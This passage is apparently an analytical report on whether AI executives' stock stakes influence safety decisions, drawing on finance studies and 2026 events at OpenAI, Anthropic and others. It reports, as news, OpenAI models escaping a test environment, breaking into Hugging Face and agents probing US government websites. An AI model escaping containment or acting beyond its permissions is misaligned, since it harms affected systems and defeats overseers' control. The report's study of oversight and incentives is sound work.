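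Gormley and his colleagues compared 143 companies in industries where at least 5% of workers had contact with a newly listed chemical and 341 companies in related industries without such contact. The listings took place between 1985 and 2004. The executives' existing stock and options predated each listing, so the new danger couldn't have influenced those holdings.

After a listing, the affected companies' shares became much more volatile. The variance of their returns rose by about 0.10 on average, and by about 0.15 if the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation above average. Executives with high vega did less to offset the new risk. They cut debt and research spending less, saved less cash, and were less likely to buy companies in unrelated businesses. Executives with high delta cut debt more and saved more cash.

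The high-delta executives in this study were protecting their companies' money. Extra cash helps a company survive lawsuits from workers with cancer, but it doesn't prevent further exposure to the chemical, and the study didn't examine whether any of the companies made their factories safer. The finding is therefore only limited encouragement about AI founders, who mostly own plain stock and so have high delta and little vega.

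The study also can't completely rule out that jobs paying in options attracted bolder people, who might have reacted less to the danger whatever their pay. Gormley and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the result held when they allowed for differences in the executives' age and experience and in the companies' finances.

The executives also protected their own money. In the year of a listing, those at the affected companies exercised about $2 million more in options than executives elsewhere. If a test revealed a new danger at Anthropic today, the lockup on its co-founders' shares would stop them from selling in response. The lockup would give them a stronger reason to fix the danger, but it could also give them a reason to play it down until they can sell.

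### Product recalls

Product recalls are closer to AI companies' safety decisions. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes a study by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of 386 chief executives at companies whose products were regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. From 2004 to 2011, companies that gave their chief executive a larger share of pay as stock options over two years were more likely to have a recall in the following year. The link was strongest for executives who were new to the job.

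Adam Wowak and his colleagues suggest that options make executives favour speed over thoroughness, which leads to mistakes in design and production. Wowak cautioned that options aren't always to blame for a recall. A company that launches many new products may prefer to pay in options and may also have more products that go wrong. Recalls also partly reflect a company's honesty. If two companies each have three suspect products, and one recalls all three while the other recalls only the worst, the second will have the better record in the data.

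According to Gilroy, founders were "more or less immune" to the effect of options, but a University of South Carolina summary (2015) says only that the link was weaker for them. Adam Wowak says this may be because founders care more about protecting their company than about a big payout.

Their large stakes could explain it just as well. If the option holder in the example were a founder who also owned 10 million shares, the gamble would bring him $15 million on average from his options but cost him $50 million on his shares. He would refuse it even if he felt no affection for the company.

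Founders may also resist recalls. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* found that companies recalled faulty medical devices more slowly if their chief executive owned a larger stake. The delay was greater for the most serious faults. Waiting also made the share price fall further once the recall came, so the delay often hurt the owners themselves. They may have hoped the fault would turn out to be harmless, which would fit the research on motivated reasoning.

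This is the least comforting result for AI founders because withholding a model, like issuing a recall, costs the company money immediately to prevent harm that might never happen. The study shows only a correlation, although it included checks for reverse causality.

Stock options may also affect what a company says about a faulty product. *Mixed Gambles in Product Recalls* (2025) links chief executives' options to the tactics companies use to manage impressions of a recall. AI companies could use similar tactics when they describe worrying test results in their own safety reports.

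### What bank chiefs lost in 2008

Many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on the way banks paid their executives. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call this view the managerial incentives hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, pay encouraged executives to take excessive risks, which made them richer at the expense of long-term shareholders.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested whether poor incentives for chief executives caused the losses at 95 American banks. Banks whose chief executives had more of their own money at stake did worse, although they should have done better if poor incentives were the cause. A bank whose chief executive had a delta one standard deviation higher, or almost five times as large, had a return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. After accounting for differences between the banks, the study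 found no clear harmful effect from options or cash bonuses.

The executives also lost an average of $31.5 million on their own shares, with a median loss of $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of them reported no share sales in 2007 or 2008, and a search found no trades that would have protected them from a fall in the share price. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the executives had taken risks they thought were good for shareholders. This fits the behaviour of the mortgage managers who bought houses for themselves before the crash.

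Their result doesn't show that a large stake makes a leader reckless. The percentage of the bank that an executive owned had no reliable connection with the bank's share returns, although the dollar value of the stake did. The result also comes from a single crisis, in which the banks that had bet on housing all lost money together. The same executives might have looked brilliant if house prices had kept rising.

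In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected that executives' losses at the end of a boom should be weighed against what they received earlier. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers had received since 2000. The next table shows the figures for the two chief executives, along with the 2006 value of their stakes from Fahlenbrach and Stulz.

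| | James Cayne, Bear Stearns | Richard Fuld, Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and options at the end of 2006 | $1,062 million | $912 million |
| Paper loss on shares since the early 2007 peak | Over $900 million | $931 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $88 million | $62 million |
| Net cash from selling shares and options, 2000–2008 | $289 million | $461 million |

Bear Stearns' five executives received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and Lehman's received about $1 billion. Their holdings at the start of 2000 had been worth about $800 million and $600 million, respectively. The executives therefore made money over the period, while shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses.

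An executive who sells half her shares after the price has doubled has recovered the original value of all her shares, even if the rest become worthless. She therefore has a reason to prefer a strategy that lifts the price for several years, even if it might ruin the company later. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that pay at the two banks created this kind of incentive. They accept that the executives didn't foresee the collapse, would have made much more if the banks had survived, and may simply have misjudged the danger.

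The two papers are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Fahlenbrach and Stulz have good evidence that bank chiefs didn't knowingly lead their banks into the 2008 crash. Bebchuk and colleagues show that at least ten executives had much less to lose than the headlines implied, but they don't show that this changed any decision. Neither paper supports the idea that a large personal stake is enough to keep a company safe.

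### How the results apply to AI leaders

These studies measure share prices, recalls and financial losses. Share price volatility is a poor measure of the danger from an AI model, because a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model would start a pandemic might not affect the share price until the pandemic began. The banking crisis spread far beyond the banks, but both papers on it count only what happened to the banks, their shareholders and their executives.

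The executives studied also had much less money at stake. In the carcinogen study, one standard deviation of delta was about $2.2 million, whereas a 1% move in Anthropic's share price changes Dario Amodei's wealth by about $287 million. Even Cayne's holding at the end of 2006 was worth less than 4% of Amodei's on 3 December 2026.

The results suggest that founders with billions in plain stock would try hard to protect the company from a visible threat to its finances. The recall study suggests that they might be slow to take a safety measure that would lower the share price. Each of Anthropic's co-founders made about $280 million from selling stock in November, nearly as much as Cayne made from his sales over nine years. But the co-founders kept nearly all of their stock, while Fuld sold more shares from 2000 to 2007 than he had left in 2008. The argument about Bear Stearns and Lehman will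 apply more strongly to Anthropic if its founders sell large amounts after the lockup.

Awards that depend on market-value targets are more like options. Shue and Townsend note that stock tied to performance usually pays nothing below a threshold and more above it, and that nearly 40% of stock and option awards had performance conditions by 2008. They found that new options affected risk three to five times as much when they were large relative to the options an executive already held.

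This suggests that such awards would affect Meta's senior executives more than Musk. Musk also owns hundreds of billions of dollars in ordinary stock, which would lose value if a gamble failed. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, owns little stock compared with what her new options could pay. But Shue and Townsend studied changes of 10–15%, far smaller than her grant, and warn that very large grants may make a cautious executive take less risk.

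Sundar Pichai's performance units are less of a concern because their payout has a maximum. If Alphabet already ranks high enough for him to earn the maximum, a gamble could reduce his payout but couldn't increase it.

The studies are least informative about leaders with no equity. Sam Altman's delta and vega from OpenAI are probably close to zero, so the company's share price gives him little financial reason to take large risks. The carcinogen study suggests that he might also do less to protect OpenAI's finances than an owner would. But that study compared executives who had larger holdings with those who had smaller ones. It didn't compare owners with people who had chosen to hold no stock, and there may be too few chief executives like Altman to make that comparison.

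## Have personal stakes affected any safety decision at a frontier AI company?

Nobody has shown that a leader's stake changed a safety decision at a frontier AI company. The most worrying evidence comes from OpenAI, whose executives told two concerned employees that tests had to move fast so that models could be released on time. But OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models twice in 2026, the second time while it was trying to raise as much as $30 billion.

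### Where judgment enters

A threshold judgment is a series of smaller decisions. A funding round, share sale or listing could influence any of them, because it sets a share price on a particular date. When bad news lowers a company's share price in an ordinary month, the price may recover and the owners lose nothing. But if the company is selling stock that month, it has to give up a larger stake to raise the same money, and any owner who sells at the same time gets less.

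AI companies choose which tests to run on their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades developers' safety practices, criticised xAI for having no data on whether its models could automate AI research. A company that is about to list has an extra reason to put off such a test, because its prospectus has to describe the serious risks it knows about and the test might reveal one.

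Evaluators then decide how hard to try to draw out a capability, for example by giving the model better tools or more attempts. If a model can break into a certain system on 5% of attempts, evaluators have a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. Stopping at ten isn't dishonest, and it will seem sensible to a team with other tests to finish before a launch date that investors have already heard about.

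Someone also has to interpret borderline results. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. That definition, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), gives no number for "many". If the model breaks into three such systems, a leader can ask for proof that it has reached the level or for proof that it hasn't. A leader who wanted a funding round to close the next week would have a reason to ask for proof that it has.

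The next decision is whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves a lot to judgment. In August 2026 the company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Executives preparing accounts for investors would prefer a cheaper system, and might sincerely conclude that it was sufficient. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

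Finally, a company can rewrite the rule. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A firm promise to pause could worry prospective investors, so dropping it before a listing could raise the share price. A rewrite can also make a rule stricter, but people who rewrite a threshold while a model is approaching it know roughly what each version would cost them.

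### OpenAI's ignored warning

The table shows OpenAI's main safety and financing events from May to November 2026.

| Date | Safety | Financing |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Sees models escaping a test environment, but lets the test continue | |
| June | Government asks it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 | Files confidential listing papers |
| July | Models break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI halts some work | |
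| August | Says its Astra model may be Critical, and describes a two-week pause | Finance chief tells staff that OpenAI will be public in 2027 |
| September | Announces a second halt | Altman rules out a 2026 listing, and private funding talks begin |
| October | Resumes training on the 1st and announces it on the 23rd | Asks investors on the 22nd to sign by the end of the next week |
| November | | Cuts the planned funding round to at most $20 billion |

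Months before the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no safeguards as a result.

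OpenAI had another warning in late May, when it saw models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation run. It concedes this in its own report on the breach, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In June OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report.

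This is the best public evidence that a commercial schedule overrode a safety concern at a frontier company, but it doesn't show why the schedule was so tight. OpenAI may have wanted strong products before its listing, but competitors were also releasing new models every few weeks, so a manager with no shares could have sent the same reply.

Staff told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, whose stake was worth nearly $30 billion, made many of the day-to-day security decisions with OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, relays these claims and the company's response that it takes every safety report seriously and has slowed some of its development. So a person with a very large stake did have a say in security decisions. But it isn't clear whether Brockman answered the two employees, and nothing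 published suggests that he was thinking about his shares.

OpenAI did accept one restriction in the month it filed. The government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI probably lost some sales by agreeing, but a company has little choice when the government asks, so the episode is weak evidence of what its leaders wanted.

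### A borderline result read cautiously

OpenAI handled the next hard case very differently. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of results. It paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, though it could easily have asked for more tests first.

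Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error) for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

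There are good reasons to discount this restraint somewhat:

- OpenAI's framework required it to slow down once it had decided that Astra might be Critical, as Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted.
- The pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued.
- The Hugging Face breach had just made headlines, so carrying on as normal would have been hard to defend.
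- Calling a model possibly "Critical" also advertises how powerful it is.

The delay was also fairly short. Mowshowitz names Astra's quality as one reason Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, so customers were apparently using a version of Astra by the end of September.

Even so, OpenAI's leaders made the more expensive choice when the rules allowed the cheaper one. If wanting a high valuation had controlled their judgment, they would more likely have said the evidence was still incomplete.

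### The postponed listing

On 11 September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026. He said it would be an "ill-advised moment" to list "given everything happening with safety", and that he was happy to delay to do what safety required. He also said that OpenAI needs to be able to make decisions that aren't obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

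Going public could make safety decisions harder for OpenAI. Investors would see the share price react to every delay, and employees would watch the price more closely because they could sell their stock. Staying private for another year therefore seems mildly good for safety, if OpenAI uses the time well.

But safety probably wasn't the only reason. The New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing. Its main consideration then was SpaceX's offering, after which the shares rose and then quickly fell. Markets were also unsteady. In August, several weeks before Altman gave his explanation, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027. OpenAI seems to have been moving towards a delay already, and the safety concerns may have settled the matter.

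The postponement also didn't leave OpenAI short of money. By 16 September it was already in talks to raise private funds (Hilotin, *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks*). In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. A private company can train models just as fast as a listed one, so the postponement wasn't itself a safety measure.

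Altman had little to lose personally from the delay, since he owns almost none of OpenAI. It mattered more to Brockman and to employees, who have to wait longer for an easy way to sell their stock. The decision fits the idea that a leader without stock finds it easier to be cautious, but it is only one decision by one person.

### A pause during a funding round

OpenAI announced its second training halt in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A few days later, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

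The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's owners. In September the company hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion. By 6 November it was seeking at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*. The pause may not have contributed to the drop, since shares in other AI companies also fell that autumn.

If OpenAI were valued at $1.25 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion, Brockman's stake of about 3.5% would be worth roughly $9 billion less. Most of that loss would disappear if the valuation recovered, but the effect of selling new shares at the lower price would last. If OpenAI raised the full $30 billion at that price, the new investors would get 2.3% of the company instead of 2.0%, which would permanently cost Brockman about $200 million. He would still be much richer than in March, because $1.25 trillion is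 47% more than OpenAI's valuation then.

A sceptic could also point out that the pause was brief. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), from the minor outlet Radar Digital. If that is right, the pause began several days before OpenAI announced it. Members of Congress were also pressing AI companies to slow down, so refusing to stop might have harmed OpenAI more than the pause did.

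OpenAI waited until 23 October to announce that it had resumed training, with internet access blocked, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. One day earlier, it had told investors that it wanted their signatures by the end of the following week. The news might have reassured them, so the timing could suggest a financial motive. But OpenAI disclosed a flaw in widely used software in the same announcement, and companies normally keep such flaws secret until there is a fix, which could explain the date on its own.

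### Anthropic's pledge and its funding

Anthropic also had a borderline case in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Later that month, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which weakened its earlier promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Both decisions suited an owner who wanted a high valuation, and Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round the same month.

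But Anthropic may have weakened its promise for the reason it gave, that less careful rivals would set the pace. Google also weakened its promise, although it doesn't depend on funding rounds, so competition between the companies is a more likely common cause than any particular financing event. Anthropic also volunteered that the Opus 4.6 assessment was uncomfortably subjective, which would be odd if it were trying to reassure investors.

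Another reason the timing is weak evidence is that the companies are nearly always raising money. Anthropic raised money in February and again in May and June 2026, filed its listing papers in June, and sold stock to the public in November. Almost any decision it made that year came within two months of one of these events, and the same is true of OpenAI for most of the year. Safety decisions would therefore tend to fall close to a financing event even if money had no influence on them.

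xAI is a similar case. Its current safety document took effect on 30 June, in the same month that SpaceX went public. But several developers were updating their frameworks because legal deadlines were approaching, which is a perfectly good explanation.

Anthropic also showed some restraint in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. This was similar to OpenAI's caution over Astra, but Anthropic gave up less because it released the model at the same time.

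In September 2026, two months before the offering, Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. He also called for slower development across the industry. The promise was risky because an evaluator could have found something embarrassing just as investors were deciding whether to buy. Four days earlier, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, so Amodei may have been responding to the criticism. Letting in evaluators doesn't directly reduce revenue, unlike delaying a model, and Anthropic won't take the more expensive step of slowing down unless its rivals do too.

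Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have a similarly documented case of giving up a lot of money for safety, though it may have delayed models without saying so. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body inside the company can stop a release without the agreement of top executives.

### Do companies with richer leaders get worse safety ratings?

The Summer 2026 index scores companies from 0 to 4. The table compares each company's score with the largest known stake held by any of its leaders or controlling owners.

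| Company | Largest known stake | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Each co-founder, about $28–29 billion | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, nearly $30 billion | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page, at least $118 billion | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, $207 billion | Fourth place |
| xAI | Elon Musk, $669 billion | 0.65 (F) |

The top three scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and xAI's comes from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

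The ratings get worse at every step as the stakes get larger, but only if Page represents Google. Five companies can appear in 120 different orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, has less than $1 billion of its stock. If he represents the company instead, about one in nine random orders would fit at least as well.

The pattern also does not hold across a larger set of companies. DeepSeek scored 0.47, below xAI, although its founder's estimated $44 billion is a small fraction of Musk's wealth. Mistral, a much smaller French company, had the lowest score.

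Changes in the rankings over time are also weak evidence about whether personal stakes affect safety decisions. In the previous index, from December 2025, xAI came fourth and Meta sixth, according to Fortune (2025). By July, xAI had fallen to seventh and Meta had risen to fourth. Musk and Zuckerberg had enormous stakes on both dates, so something else must have changed. Anthropic came first both times, although its founders' estimated wealth roughly quadrupled in between.

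The index also doesn't measure the quality of individual decisions. Seven experts graded 37 indicators, mostly using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. A company can publish excellent policies and then ignore them in a hard case. The index only covers evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect the breach.

### Why five or six companies aren't enough

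The companies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of wealth. Musk and Zuckerberg have the largest stakes in the table, but they are also the only two who can single-handedly outvote all other shareholders. Their companies' lower ratings could be due to their wealth, their control, or neither. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its high rating may reflect the people it attracted. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, while the others depend much more on AI. With only five or six companies, several of these explanations fit the ratings about equally well.

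Even Altman is a poor comparison for leaders with large stakes, because he runs OpenAI with Brockman and many employees who do own stock.

Comparing decisions within companies would work better, but it would require many decisions. Suppose leaders judge that a model is safe enough in 60% of borderline cases at ordinary times and in 80% when a financing event is close. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 80 borderline decisions from ordinary times and 80 from close to a financing event. No frontier company has published close to that many, and the published ones may not be typical.

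### Evidence that could settle the question

Internal records would be much more useful than more dates from news reports. A good decision record would show when a test result arrived, who saw it, what they recommended, and who changed that recommendation. If a company repeatedly lowered its own risk estimates just before funding rounds without running any new tests, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation. Board minutes could show whether directors discussed the share price and a release in the same meeting. The minutes would be less useful for detecting biased beliefs, because people who don't notice their bias won't mention it.

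At listed companies, trading plans could help show whether personal stakes affected a safety decision. US executives often arrange their share sales months ahead, which protects them from accusations of trading on inside information. If an executive set up a plan soon after a worrying test and scheduled the sales for just before the company published the result, investigators would have good reason to look further. An executive who kept buying stock after seeing the same result would probably have believed that the model was safe, though possibly for bad reasons. Anthropic's co-founders can't sell until May 2027 at the earliest, so their plans can't yet provide much evidence.

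Staff have provided the most revealing evidence so far, in the emails about OpenAI's tests. Such disclosures may become rarer. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who had exchanged disappearing messages with a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Whoever is right about the firings, they give other employees a reason to be careful about whom they talk to.

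The independent evaluators that Anthropic promised to let in could provide a more direct test. Before each release, they could record their own risk estimate from the same evidence the company's leaders see, without knowing the leaders' conclusions. If the leaders' estimates were usually lower, and the gap widened before share sales, the leaders' stakes would become a much more likely explanation.
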